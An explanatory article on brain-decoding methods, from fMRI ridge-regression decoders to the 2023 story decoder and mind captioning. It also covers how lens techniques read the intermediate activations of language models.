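# Brain-decoding methods as a way to read the internal states of language models

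## What is being read in a brain scan and in a language model

Brain decoding means inferring what a person perceives, recalls or imagines from a recording of their brain activity. Since 2023, neuroscientists have used language models to turn brain scans into continuous text, beginning with rough paraphrases of stories that people heard in the scanner. A large language model also has an internal state, made up of millions of numbers that its developers can record in full but that are unlabeled. Can brain-decoding methods turn those numbers into words, and would the words describe the model accurately?

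### What an fMRI scan records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue uses oxygen, and the body responds by sending it more oxygen-rich blood than it needs. The scanner can detect this surplus because oxygenated and deoxygenated blood behave differently in a magnetic field. It divides the brain into voxels, cubes of tissue a few millimetres across, and records one number per voxel in each image. Standard settings produce an image of the whole brain every two to three seconds, according to *Functional MRI in the Investigation of Blast-Related Traumatic Brain Injury*.

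The blood responds slowly to neural activity. After a short burst, the fMRI signal peaks at about 5 to 6 seconds and returns to baseline at 12 to 15 seconds. In most of the brain it changes by only about 0.5 to 1.5 percent, which is small compared with the noise. These figures come from *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*. Neuroscientists call the curve of this rise and fall the haemodynamic response function. To predict the signal from a series of stimuli, they add together copies of the curve, one starting at each stimulus.

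A person listening to speech hears several words between one brain image and the next, while the responses to earlier words are still under way, so each image mixes the responses to many words. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* compares the result to a long-exposure photograph of a crowded pavement and reports that up to about 20 words contribute to a single image.

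The fMRI signal also mixes different kinds of neural activity. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, explains that it reflects the mass activity of many neurons and may not distinguish excitation from inhibition. In experiments on monkeys, the blood response was undiminished even where neurons had stopped firing, because the tissue was still receiving and processing input. Better scanners are unlikely to fix this, since the limits come from the brain's circuitry.

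Four years earlier, in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis had written that fMRI "is not and will never be a mind reader". He granted that decoding methods pick up small differences between conditions that simpler analyses miss, but objected that these differences do not reveal the neural mechanism behind them. A decoder can still work when the mechanism is unknown, as long as different meanings produce reliably different patterns across many voxels.

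### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe the update at layer l in a form that simplifies to

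hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, aₗ is the output of the layer's attention module, which moves information between token positions, and mₗ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. The formula omits some rescaling steps. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

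An activation is the value of this vector at one layer for one token. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. A passage of 100 tokens therefore produces 4,800 activations, or 7.68 million numbers, and a researcher can copy all of them exactly.

At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the last activation by its output matrix, U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The two ends of the stack are fairly easy to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the vector at the bottom holds hardly anything beyond which token it stands for, while the final layer yields the prediction directly. The model does its work in the layers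 between, where there is no such direct way to interpret the vector.

### The logit lens

The simplest way to read a middle layer is to treat it as if it were the last one. This method, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It takes the activation hₗ, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and skips all the layers that remain:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(U · norm(hₗ))

The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. The method requires no additional training because it uses the model's own output matrix.

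*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes an example using Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", which doesn't name the spider. The example examines layers from 15 up. In the lower of these, the lens gives loose continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear among the top tokens after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. The lens therefore shows an unspoken step of the reasoning, identifying the spider, but only in the late layers.

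The logit lens assumes that a concept points in the same direction at every layer. But a model could rotate its vectors at each layer without losing information, and the lens would still produce gibberish. Real models do drift in this way, and Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that the logit lens does not yield plausible predictions on some of them, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

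Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer before the output matrix. They train it so that each layer's readout comes as close as possible to the model's final output. This makes the readings more reliable but also changes what they measure, because the training rewards producing the final answer even at early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step.

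Gurnee and colleagues correct for the drift differently, with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to an activation alters the final layer at the same and later positions, then average the effect over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix, J, that replaces the skipped layers, so the readout becomes softmax(U · norm(J hₗ)). With this lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 of the Gemma example and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24.

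These lenses return single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write comes out in fragments. Barez and colleagues give the example of a reader who sees only "photo" and cannot tell that it belongs to "photoperiodism". They also caution that a token decoded by the logit lens shows at most what can be recovered from an activation. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a similar question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they replaced the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

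### Semantic features and the two directions of mapping

Neuroscientists have to learn the link between brain activity and language from examples, because a brain has no output matrix they could use. They record people reading or hearing known text and represent that text by its semantic features, a vector taken from a language model that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. Older studies used simpler models that derive a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. More recent ones use the activations of a transformer. Brain decoding therefore already uses activations to measure meaning, which is part of the reason it is tempting to apply the same tools to the model itself.

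Call the text s, its semantic features f(s), and the recorded response r, with one entry per voxel. An encoding model runs from text to brain:

r = W f(s)

A decoding model runs from brain to text:

f = V r

W and V are matrices of weights that researchers estimate from the examples, and both equations hold only approximately. V is generally not the inverse of W, because W minimises the error in predicting each voxel, while V minimises the error in predicting each semantic feature.

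The choice of direction determines how a decoder gets to words. An encoding model cannot produce text on its own, so a person or program has to propose candidate sentences. The model predicts the brain response to each, and the decoder keeps the candidates whose predictions best match the recording. The 2023 story decoder works this way. A decoding model produces a point in the space of meanings in one step, but a further search has to find words near it. The same formulas apply to a language model, with r as an activation.

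Researchers usually fit either matrix by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, show why the penalty is necessary. Each of their decoders had to learn from scans of 180 concepts, with 5,000 voxels per scan. With so many more voxels than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them fit its noise. For each semantic feature, they therefore chose the weights b and the constant b₀ that minimise

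‖Xb + b₀ − z‖² + λ‖b‖²

X holds the scans, one per row, and z holds the true value of the feature for each concept. The first term measures the prediction error. The second grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much it counts. If X and z are centred on zero, the constant is zero and the solution is b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀz, where I is the identity matrix. Without λ, the matrix in brackets would have no inverse, because there are only 180 scans for 5,000 weights. Pereira and colleagues set λ separately for each feature by cross-validation, which means checking predictions on training examples held back from the fit. An encoding model uses the same procedure to predict each voxel from the features.

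### From single concepts to sentences

Pereira and colleagues wanted a decoder that would work on any topic, including abstract ones, after limited scanning. Their semantic features were GloVe vectors, which represent each word by 300 numbers based on how often it occurs near other words. Scanning a person on every word would take far too long, so they sorted about 30,000 words into 200 clusters of related meaning, dropped 20 that were hard to interpret, and picked one representative word by hand from each of the remaining 180.

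Sixteen people then saw the 180 words in the scanner. Most words are ambiguous, so each appeared in a sentence, with a picture, and among five related words, four to six times in each format. The researchers averaged the repetitions to produce one brain image per concept, covering about 50,000 voxels of grey matter. Logothetis puts the cortex at some 10 billion neurons, so each voxel pools roughly 200,000 of them. The researchers kept the 5,000 voxels that best predicted the semantic features.

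They first trained the decoder on 170 concepts at a time and tested it on the other 10. The main score was pairwise accuracy, which measures how often the vectors decoded from two scans are matched to the right words when the two words are given. Guessing would score 0.5, and the decoder averaged 0.77. With scans from only one format, it scored 0.73 for pictures, 0.69 for sentences and 0.64 for groups of related words.

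In the harder test, the researchers applied a decoder trained only on single concepts to scans of people reading whole sentences. They represented each sentence by the average of its content words' vectors. They ran the test on two independent sets of encyclopedia-style and narrative passages, and gave the decoder to their funding agency before the second set was used. Rank accuracy, in the last row below, measures how high the correct sentence comes when all sentences in the set are ranked by similarity to the decoded vector. It runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as chance.

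| Test | First set (384 sentences, 8 people) | Second set (243 sentences, 6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from different topics | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Pairs from different passages on one topic | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Pairs from the same passage | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Rank accuracy among all sentences | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The scores were above chance for every participant on every test, even when both sentences were about the same thing, such as an accordion. The scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used decoding results from the first experiment to decide whom to scan again. Visual appearance does not seem to explain the scores, since a decoder restricted to voxels in the brain's language network scored 0.75 and 0.80 on pairs from different topics, while one restricted to the visual network scored 0.65 and 0.69.

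These results still fall far short of reading sentences from a brain scan. A rank accuracy of 0.76 among 384 sentences means the correct one ranked about 93rd on average. In a more open test, Pereira and colleagues ranked their whole vocabulary by similarity to each decoded vector. At least one word of the actual sentence was in the top 1 percent, or about 300 words, for 24 percent of sentences in the first set and 33 percent in the second.

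The decoder also could not write sentences. An average of word vectors ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical features. When the researchers switched to vectors computed from whole sentences, the scores barely changed, which suggests that telling sentences apart depended mostly on their vocabulary. To produce running text, a decoder would need features that reflect word order and a source of plausible sentences to test against the scan. The story decoder of 2023 used a language model for both.

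## The 2023 decoder that turns fMRI recordings into stories

In May 2023, Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth of the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder in *Nature Neuroscience* that produces running text from fMRI recordings. *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, a 2022 conference abstract by Tang, LeBel and colleagues, notes that earlier decoders that worked without surgery could only identify a stimulus from a small set of letters, words or phrases. The new decoder could follow a story for many minutes and paraphrase it. It combines an encoding model with a language model that supplies candidate texts.

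### Learning how one brain responds to stories

Three people each spent 16 hours in the scanner listening to stories, mostly autobiographical monologues from *The Moth Radio Hour* and *Modern Love*. The scanner recorded one image every two seconds, or roughly 29,000 per person, compared with the 180 images that Pereira and colleagues used to train each of their decoders.

The team took its semantic features from GPT-1, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2018. Before extracting the features, they trained the model further on text that resembled the stories. Rainey (2024), in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology*, a philosophical critique of the decoder, quotes the amounts as over 200 million words of Reddit comments, plus 240 stories that came from the same two programmes but were not used in the scanning experiment.

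Sato and Kobayashi (2025), in *Decoding Semantic Representations in the Brain Under Language Stimuli*, rebuilt the decoder and describe how the remaining parts fit together. For each word, they feed the word and the five before it into GPT-1 and take the activation at layer 9, a vector of 768 numbers. A filter then blends the vectors of neighbouring words into a single vector x per brain image. Because the blood responds late, the prediction for the image at time t uses the vectors from one to four images earlier, which covers a delay of two to eight seconds:

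r̂ₜ = W₁xₜ₋₁ + W₂xₜ₋₂ + W₃xₜ₋₃ + W₄xₜ₋₄

Each delay has its own weights, so the regression can learn how quickly each voxel responds. Ridge regression estimates the resulting 3,072 weights per voxel from the training stories. The decoder then uses only the 10,000 voxels that the model predicts best on held-out training data.

Even the best voxels are noisy. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, July 2026) reports a replication in which one participant's 100 best-predicted voxels had an average correlation of 0.34 between predicted and recorded activity. The decoder depends on pooling thousands of such weak signals.

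A second, smaller model estimates when the person heard a word. It uses activity in the auditory cortex to predict how many words fell between two images. In Sato and Kobayashi's version, its predicted counts had a correlation of 0.74 with the true counts.

### Scoring a candidate text

Let S be a sequence of words and R the recording. The decoder looks for the S that is most probable given R, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into two parts:

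P(S | R) ∝ P(R | S) · P(S)

P(S) is the language prior, the probability that someone would say S at all. P(R | S) is the likelihood, the probability of this recording if the person had heard S. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, describe the likelihood as a multivariate Gaussian distribution centred on the encoding model's prediction. Its logarithm is

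log P(R | S) = −½ (r − r̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − r̂) + constant

Here r is the recorded activity and r̂ is the activity predicted for S. Σ is the noise covariance, which describes how large the errors in each voxel tend to be and how errors correlate between voxels. The team estimates Σ from the encoding model's errors on stories that were not used to fit the model.

A small invented example shows what Σ does. Suppose the decoded text so far ends in "I walked", and the language model proposes two ways to go on. The decoder has three voxels:

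| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Predicted for "to the window" | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Predicted for "to the car" | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

The errors are (0.6, 0.6, 0.2) for the window and (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) for the car. If the noise in each voxel is independent and has a variance of 1, the score depends only on the sum of squared errors. That sum is 0.76 for the window and 0.38 for the car, so the car is about 1.2 times as likely as the window.

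Now suppose that the noise in voxels 1 and 2 has a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the same blood vessel supplies both. With errors e₁, e₂ and e₃, the expression (r − r̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − r̂) becomes

(e₁² + e₂² − 1.6 e₁e₂) / 0.36 + e₃²

This gives 0.44 for the window and 1.65 for the car, so the window is now about 1.8 times as likely. The window prediction is too low by the same amount in both linked voxels, which shared noise can easily cause. The car prediction is too low in one voxel and too high in the other, which shared noise rarely causes.

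The decoder cannot score every possible sequence of words, so it uses a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial texts. Each time the auditory model detects a new word, the language model lists likely next words for each of these texts. The encoding model predicts the brain activity for each extended text, and the decoder keeps the texts that make the recorded activity most likely. Because it keeps several texts, the decoder can recover from a poor word choice.

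Sato and Kobayashi kept five texts at a time and started each with a pronoun, such as "I" or "she". For the next word, they took the most probable words that together made up 90 percent of the language model's probability, then dropped any that were less than a tenth as probable as the top one. The language prior therefore filters out unlikely words before the decoder compares the candidates with the scan.

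### Why the search runs from text to brain

A decoding model that goes straight from scan to words is hard to build because the blood response is slow and mixes some 20 words into each image. Rainey quotes the 2023 paper's description of this as an "ill-posed inverse problem", because there are many more words than images to recover them from, and many different texts would produce nearly the same images.

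Predicting the scan from the text avoids this ambiguity, because the encoding model predicts exactly one response for each text, adding up the delayed effects of words that overlap. Several texts can still fit the scan equally well, but the language model has already excluded the ones that nobody would say. Decoding a language model instead of a brain would not require fitting an encoding model, because running the network on a candidate text gives its activations exactly.

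*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) describes a decoder by Ye and colleagues that predicts text embeddings from fMRI recordings and includes them in a large language model's prompt.

### What the decoder recovered from heard stories

The team tested each decoder on stories that were not used to train it. In one, the narrator gets up from an air mattress and presses their face "against the glass of the bedroom window", expecting to see eyes but finding only darkness. The decoded version quoted in Scientific American begins "i just continued to walk up to the window and open the glass" and ends with the narrator looking out and seeing nothing. In another story, the decoder turned "I don't have my driver's license yet" into "she has not even started to learn to drive yet", according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity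 into words* (2023).

Paraphrases like these are hard to score. Counted word by word, the decoder was wrong 92 to 94 percent of the time, according to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans*. So the team also used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts using a language model's vectors. They set the chance level by having the decoder's language model write text without brain data, and the decoder beat chance at 72 to 82 percent of time points. People who had read only the decoded text answered 9 of 16 comprehension questions about the original story. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), about half of the decoded text closely matches the intended meaning.

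The decoder tends to miss names and places and confuse pronouns. Huth told reporters that it "doesn't know who is doing what to whom". GPT-1's features, unlike the averaged word vectors of 2018, reflect word order, so the decoder could in principle keep track of this, but it often fails to.

Longer transcripts also contain many invented details. Sato and Kobayashi ran the original GPT-1 setup on a story in which a woman digs out a pack of matches that has been through the laundry. The decoder turned one participant's scans into a scene where somebody finds "a huge pile of cash", and another's into one where somebody opens a bag and finds "a large amount of weed". In both versions somebody still discovers a hidden object, but the object is made up, and nothing in the text marks it as less reliable than the rest. These scans were also cleaner than usual, because Sato and Kobayashi averaged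 them over five hearings of the story.

Antonello and colleagues measured how much information a single fMRI image carries about a passage, without generating text. For each of about 900 images, they ranked the true passage against more than 140,000 others by likelihood. For the participant whose scans were easiest to decode, they estimate that the GPT-1 encoding model extracted 11.1 bits per image, enough to narrow about 2,200 equally likely passages down to one. With features from Llama-2, a much larger model, the estimate rose to 13.9 bits, and the true passage came first for over 30 percent of images.

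The researchers then replaced the encoding model's predictions with the average of nine real recordings of the same person hearing the same story. This added another 2.7 bits. Some of the decoder's errors therefore come from the encoding model, and a better encoding model would reduce them even with the same scanner.

### Imagined stories and silent films

In a second test, participants silently told themselves one-minute excerpts from *Modern Love* stories. Afterwards they told the stories aloud, which gave the team a text to compare with the decoder's output. The decoder was less accurate than on heard speech but better than chance, and the researchers could tell from its output which of five stories a person had imagined.

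In one example from a news report that Portside republished, a participant imagined looking for "a message from my wife saying that she had changed her mind" and was coming back. The decoder produced "she would come to me and say she misses me". This output includes the hoped-for reunion but leaves out the message and the change of mind.

The team also showed participants short animated films without sound. *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* (Freeman, 2023) reports that the decoded text resembled the films' audio descriptions for blind viewers more than chance would predict. Huth took this to mean that the decoder picks up something "deeper than language". The encoding model had learned only from speech, so its success shows that films and stories evoke related brain activity. But the viewers may have been silently putting the plot into words, in which case the decoder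 would still be working from language.

### Other people's brains and unwilling participants

The team then applied decoders trained on one person to another person's scans, and the results were "barely above chance", according to MIT Technology Review's *Brain scans can translate a person's thoughts into words*. They also asked participants to resist the decoder while listening to a story. When participants named and imagined animals, did arithmetic or told themselves a different story, the decoder could no longer recover what they were hearing.

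In a related experiment, Tang and colleagues played two stories at once while the participant attended to one of them. They found that the decoder reconstructed the attended story.

The team presented these experiments mainly as evidence about mental privacy, but they also work as controls because each one leaves the language model and the search unchanged. If the decoder's success came from GPT-1's ability to predict this kind of story, it would have done about as well with another person's encoding model or with a distracted listener. The loss of accuracy shows that the scan contributed information, and that this information depended on what the listener attended to.

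The decoder failed on other people's brains partly because two brains can represent the same meanings in different places, so a voxel in one has no natural counterpart in the other. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, trained a converter to handle this. They recorded a new participant and two reference participants as they listened to the same stories or watched the same silent films, then used linear regression to predict each reference voxel from the new participant's voxels. The converted scans could go into the decoders that the team had trained on the reference participants.

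Decoding reached 9.2 standard deviations above chance with 70 minutes of shared stories and 8.3 with 70 minutes of silent films, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of the participant's own data. The full study appeared in *Current Biology* in 2025, and *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) describes the training as taking about an hour. Because silent films are enough, the method might suit people who have lost the ability to understand speech, but it still requires them to cooperate during the alignment scans and afterwards.

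Tang and Huth later applied the same idea to encoding models in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (2026). They fit an encoding model to the reference participants and multiplied its weights by a matrix that converts the reference participants' activity into the new person's. Across four participants, the combined model predicted responses to a new story better than a model trained only on the same small amount of the new person's data. Its accuracy also improved as they added reference participants. Extra people may help less without such alignment. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* found that recording more data from each person improved decoding more than recording additional people, at least with eight participants and 13.5 hours each.

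### Replication and the choice of language model

Suvakovic and colleagues rebuilt the ridge regression decoder and tested it on three new stories heard by one of the original participants. Their main score was METEOR, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts matching words, with credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word.

| Setup | Average METEOR |
|---|---|
| Original 2023 decoder, on a different story | 0.16–0.17 |
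| Replication with 10,000 voxels | 0.134 |
| With 15,000 voxels | 0.140 |
| With 15,000 voxels and GPT-2 proposing words | 0.144 |
| Best setup chosen separately for each story | 0.149 |

The last figure is somewhat inflated, because they chose the setup for each story by its score on that same story. With one setup for all three stories, the best result is 0.144. The shortfall from the original is hard to interpret because the test stories and training splits differ. Within the replication, the basic decoder's scores ranged from 0.121 to 0.148 across stories, a spread about as large as the shortfall.

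The replication matched the original's BERTScore of about 0.81. This match only weakly supports the original result, because fMRIFlamingo, a second decoder in the same paper, scored 0.77 on a whole story and did just as well when its scans were set to zero.

Sato and Kobayashi tested whether a better language model makes a better decoder. They compared the fine-tuned GPT-1 with the same model before fine-tuning and with two much larger models, Llama 3 and OPT. Each model supplied the semantic features and proposed words. The larger models predicted brain activity more accurately but decoded slightly worse than either version of GPT-1. Measured by BERTScore, the fine-tuned GPT-1 beat chance at 94 percent of time points in the participant shown, while the other three models did so at 28 to 44 percent.

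Much of that lead came from the language prior. Even without a scan, the fine-tuned GPT-1 generated text that scored higher on BERTScore than the other models' decodings. Fine-tuning had made its output resemble a *Moth* story, and its small vocabulary made it more likely to produce the right words. When Sato and Kobayashi used a measure that depends less on shared vocabulary, the gap narrowed, and the decodings from all four models scored higher than the text GPT-1 had generated without a scan.

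Antonello and colleagues separated the two jobs by letting GPT-1 propose the words throughout and changing only the semantic features, from GPT-1's to Llama-2's. Average performance rose from 16.0 to 17.5 standard deviations above chance, so better features help even when the same model proposes the words. They gained more by running the decoder up to 50 times with slightly different encoding models and searching for the text closest in meaning to all the results. This brought the Llama-2 version to 23.0, but decoding 15 minutes of scanning took about 500 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Averaging over many runs probably helps because a detail invented in one run tends to be missing from the others.

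### Does the decoder read mental content?

Rainey's critique, published by Cambridge University Press, accepts that the decoder works but denies that it reads anyone's mind. In Rainey's view, the decoder attaches labels to brain states. It has learned to match certain patterns of activity with certain words, and it fills in the rest from associations in the language model's training text. Rainey argues that calling the result the meaning of the person's thought would confuse a word's meaning with what the word refers to.

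Rainey illustrates the difference with Clark Kent and Superman. The two names refer to the same man, but they are not interchangeable in a story because the story depends on what people know about each. Rainey argues that a system that matches brain activity to words does not understand that the names refer to the same man, so it could not be right or wrong about which one a person had in mind.

The argument also draws on a real passage in which the narrator has no shoes or wallet and is crying, but is all right because she still has her cigarettes. The decoder produced "we got in my car and I was crying I didn't have my purse", then mentioned having no money for gas, and left out the cigarettes. Rainey suggests that the purse and the money appear because crying and lacking things occur together in the training text. On this view, readers who find the paraphrase close enough are relying on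 the flexibility of language, not on anything the decoder extracted from the brain.

Rainey also cites Charles Rathkopf and colleagues' definition of mind reading, which requires that the prediction use only neural data. A decoder that contains a language model does not meet this requirement.

The imagined stories are a problem for part of this argument. Rainey describes the decoder as labelling the brain's response to a stimulus, but no story was playing during silent storytelling. The researchers could identify the story only from activity that the participant's own thinking produced. The experiment with two simultaneous stories supports the same objection, because the output followed the listener's attention. In both cases the decoded text carried information about a mental state, not just about a sound.

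However, this evidence does not show that the decoder could follow an unplanned thought. Picking one of five stories takes only about 2.3 bits of information, and the researchers knew all five in advance. The participants were also reciting stories they had rehearsed. Rathkopf's definition excludes cases in which the subject deliberately produces conventional symbols during the test, and silently reciting a story in words is arguably such a case.

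The condition that a decoder use only neural data seems too strict. People listening to speech in a noisy room rely partly on what they expect to hear, and they still hear what the speaker said. A decoder can rely on expectations too, as long as the scan adds information, and the tests with other people's brains and distracted listeners show that it does. In the Clark Kent example, thinking of a clumsy reporter presumably produces different brain activity from thinking of a caped hero, as Rainey allows. A decoder could then favour one name over the other without understanding that both belong to the same man, although the 2023 decoder misses most names and could not do this reliably.

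Rainey argues, more fundamentally, that reasons connect thoughts while physical causes connect brain states, so no series of labelled brain states amounts to a thought. This argument would apply equally to a decoder that got every word right. It concerns what counts as mind reading and has little bearing on how far to trust a decoded text.

On that practical question, the purse example is the stronger part of the critique. We can tell from the scores that the scan influenced the text as a whole, but not whether it was responsible for a particular word. Sato and Kobayashi point out that decoded text can also closely match the story that was playing without accurately describing the brain's state, since the listener may have been thinking of something else. They suggest checking the text by predicting the brain activity it should evoke and comparing that with the recording.

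## Mind captioning, which describes what a person sees or recalls

The 2023 decoder learned from scans of people listening to speech. In *Mind captioning* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Tomoyasu Horikawa, a neuroscientist at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, trained a decoder on scans of people watching silent videos. The decoder writes a sentence about each video.

Mind captioning uses a linear decoding model to convert a brain scan into semantic features, then searches for a sentence with matching features. In one test, Horikawa ran the search without brain data, using features taken from a language model, which makes the study directly relevant to reading a model's activations.

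### From a scan to semantic features

Six people watched 2,180 web clips showing a wide range of objects, places and actions. The clips lasted 6.6 seconds on average, and online workers wrote 20 captions for each. Horikawa ran the captions through DeBERTa-large, a language model that reads a whole text at once. For each clip, he averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each caption and then over the 20 captions, which gave one vector per layer.

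These averages still reflect word order, unlike the averaged word vectors of Pereira and colleagues, because each DeBERTa activation depends on the words around it.

Horikawa also reduced each viewing to a single brain image. He shifted the scans by four seconds to allow for the slow blood response, then averaged them over the clip. He then trained a ridge regression model to predict every number in the DeBERTa vectors from up to 50,000 voxels across the whole brain. The training set contained 2,108 clips, each seen once. Participants saw each of the other 72 clips five times, and Horikawa averaged the five images to reduce noise. Scanning took about 17 hours per person, including the recall sessions.

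He chose DeBERTa from 42 language models because it predicted brain activity best on the training data. Across the 42, models that predicted brain activity better also tended to produce better captions. Sato and Kobayashi found no such benefit in the story decoder, perhaps because they changed the model that proposed the words at the same time.

### Why the decoder is linear

Some earlier researchers passed decoded features to a nonlinear captioning model trained on labelled pictures. Horikawa objects that such a model can write a full sentence even when its input identifies only the objects in a scene. Given a man and a horse, it might write that the man is riding the horse, because they usually appear together that way. Researchers could not then tell whether the riding came from the brain activity or from the captioning model. A linear decoder only computes a weighted sum of voxel signals,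 so it is much less able to add a relationship that those signals don't contain.

A theoretical argument also supports linear decoders. Like them, a neuron can weight and add its inputs, so *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes linearly decodable information as "explicit", meaning that a downstream neuron could read it out directly. Many neuroscientists go further and take successful decoding as good evidence that the brain represents the information, an inference that *Decoding the Brain* calls the decoder's dictum.

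This argument is weaker for a decoder that uses the whole brain. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) points out that no brain region could read out signals from all over the brain, so only the researcher reads them together. A linear decoder may combine voxels in ways that no neuron does.

The practical case for a linear decoder is stronger. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026) found that linear maps consistently beat shallow nonlinear ones on fMRI data, and suggested that the pretrained features already contain most of the nonlinear structure a decoder needs. The same is true of mind captioning, whose linear decoder predicts features from a large nonlinear model trained on text. Keeping the decoder linear therefore does not keep a language model's expectations out of the result.

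### Searching for a sentence that fits

Nobody can check every possible sentence, so the search improves a few drafts step by step. A second language model, RoBERTa-large, proposes the words. It learned to fill in blanks in text, using the words on both sides of each gap. Every round has three steps:

1. **Masking.** The program replaces words with a blank or inserts a blank between them. "Metal shapes" might become "___ shapes" or "metal ___ shapes". The program picks five of these versions at random for each draft.
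2. **Refilling.** RoBERTa completes each version in five ways, sampling from the words it finds likely in that context.
3. **Selection.** DeBERTa computes the features of all the old and new drafts, and the program keeps the five that best match the features decoded from the scan.

Starting from five drafts, a round compares at most 5 × 5 × 5 + 5 = 130 texts. The program runs 100 rounds, repeats the whole search five times and keeps the best text. It ranks the drafts by

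score = r / l^0.1

Here r is the correlation between the draft's features and the decoded ones, averaged over DeBERTa's layers, and l is the draft's length in tokens. Horikawa added the length penalty partly because a long draft can reach a higher correlation by fitting noise in the decoded features. The penalty can change which draft scores higher. For example, a 10-token draft with a correlation of 0.94 beats a 20-token draft with a correlation of 1.

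The story decoder's beam search adds words only at the end of a text, whereas mind captioning can revise any word at any point. This suits a visual scene, because the parts of a scene have no set order. However, mind captioning compares drafts only with the features decoded from the scan, not with the scan itself, so it cannot recover anything the linear decoder missed.

Every search starts from a placeholder for an unknown word. If it started from a real sentence, parts of that sentence might remain after all 100 rounds and look like decoded content. The placeholder removes this source of bias, but RoBERTa's estimates of which words are likely still influence every word that follows.

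Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity—And Writes Captions for It* shows how one caption developed for a clip of a person jumping from the top of a waterfall. The first draft was "spring flow". By the tenth round it was "above rapid falling water fall", and by the hundredth it was "a person jumps over a deep water fall on a mountain ridge". The final text includes the person, the jump and the waterfall, but slightly misdescribes the jump, which was from the top of the waterfall rather than over it.

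### Captions of watched and recalled videos

Horikawa scored each caption by comparing it with human captions of the correct clip and of up to 99 other clips chosen at random. With 100 candidates, the correct clip ranked first about 50 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent by chance. The captions outperformed both the closest matches from a database of about 4.1 million existing captions and the output of a nonlinear captioning model.

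The 50 percent figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the similarity measure behind it uses the same DeBERTa features that the search tries to match. Still, measures based on shared words and on a different model's vectors also separated the right clip from the wrong ones in all six participants. A caption can pass this test while getting details wrong, because random clips are fairly easy to tell apart; few of them will involve both a person and a waterfall.

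For the recall test, participants read a short description of one of the 72 test clips, closed their eyes and replayed the clip in their mind, five times per clip. Although the decoder was trained only on watched clips, it identified the recalled clip among 100 about 30 percent of the time on average, according to NTT (2025), and nearly 40 percent of the time for the best participants. Picking one clip out of 100 is much harder than picking one of five imagined stories, as the story decoder did. Horikawa also obtained understandable captions from single recall attempts, without averaging.

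The written cues complicate this result because each cue was one of the clip's 20 captions, which were also used for scoring. The blood response is slow, so activity from reading the cue could have carried over into the recall period. Horikawa checked this by decoding the reading period. The results were worse than during recall for everyone, and closer to chance for all but one participant, so leftover activity from reading probably doesn't explain the effect. He also argues that a decoder trained on silent video should respond mainly to visual content. This argument is weaker because the story decoder was trained only on speech and still worked on silent films. A participant who silently repeated the cue while recalling the clip might therefore have produced a similar caption.

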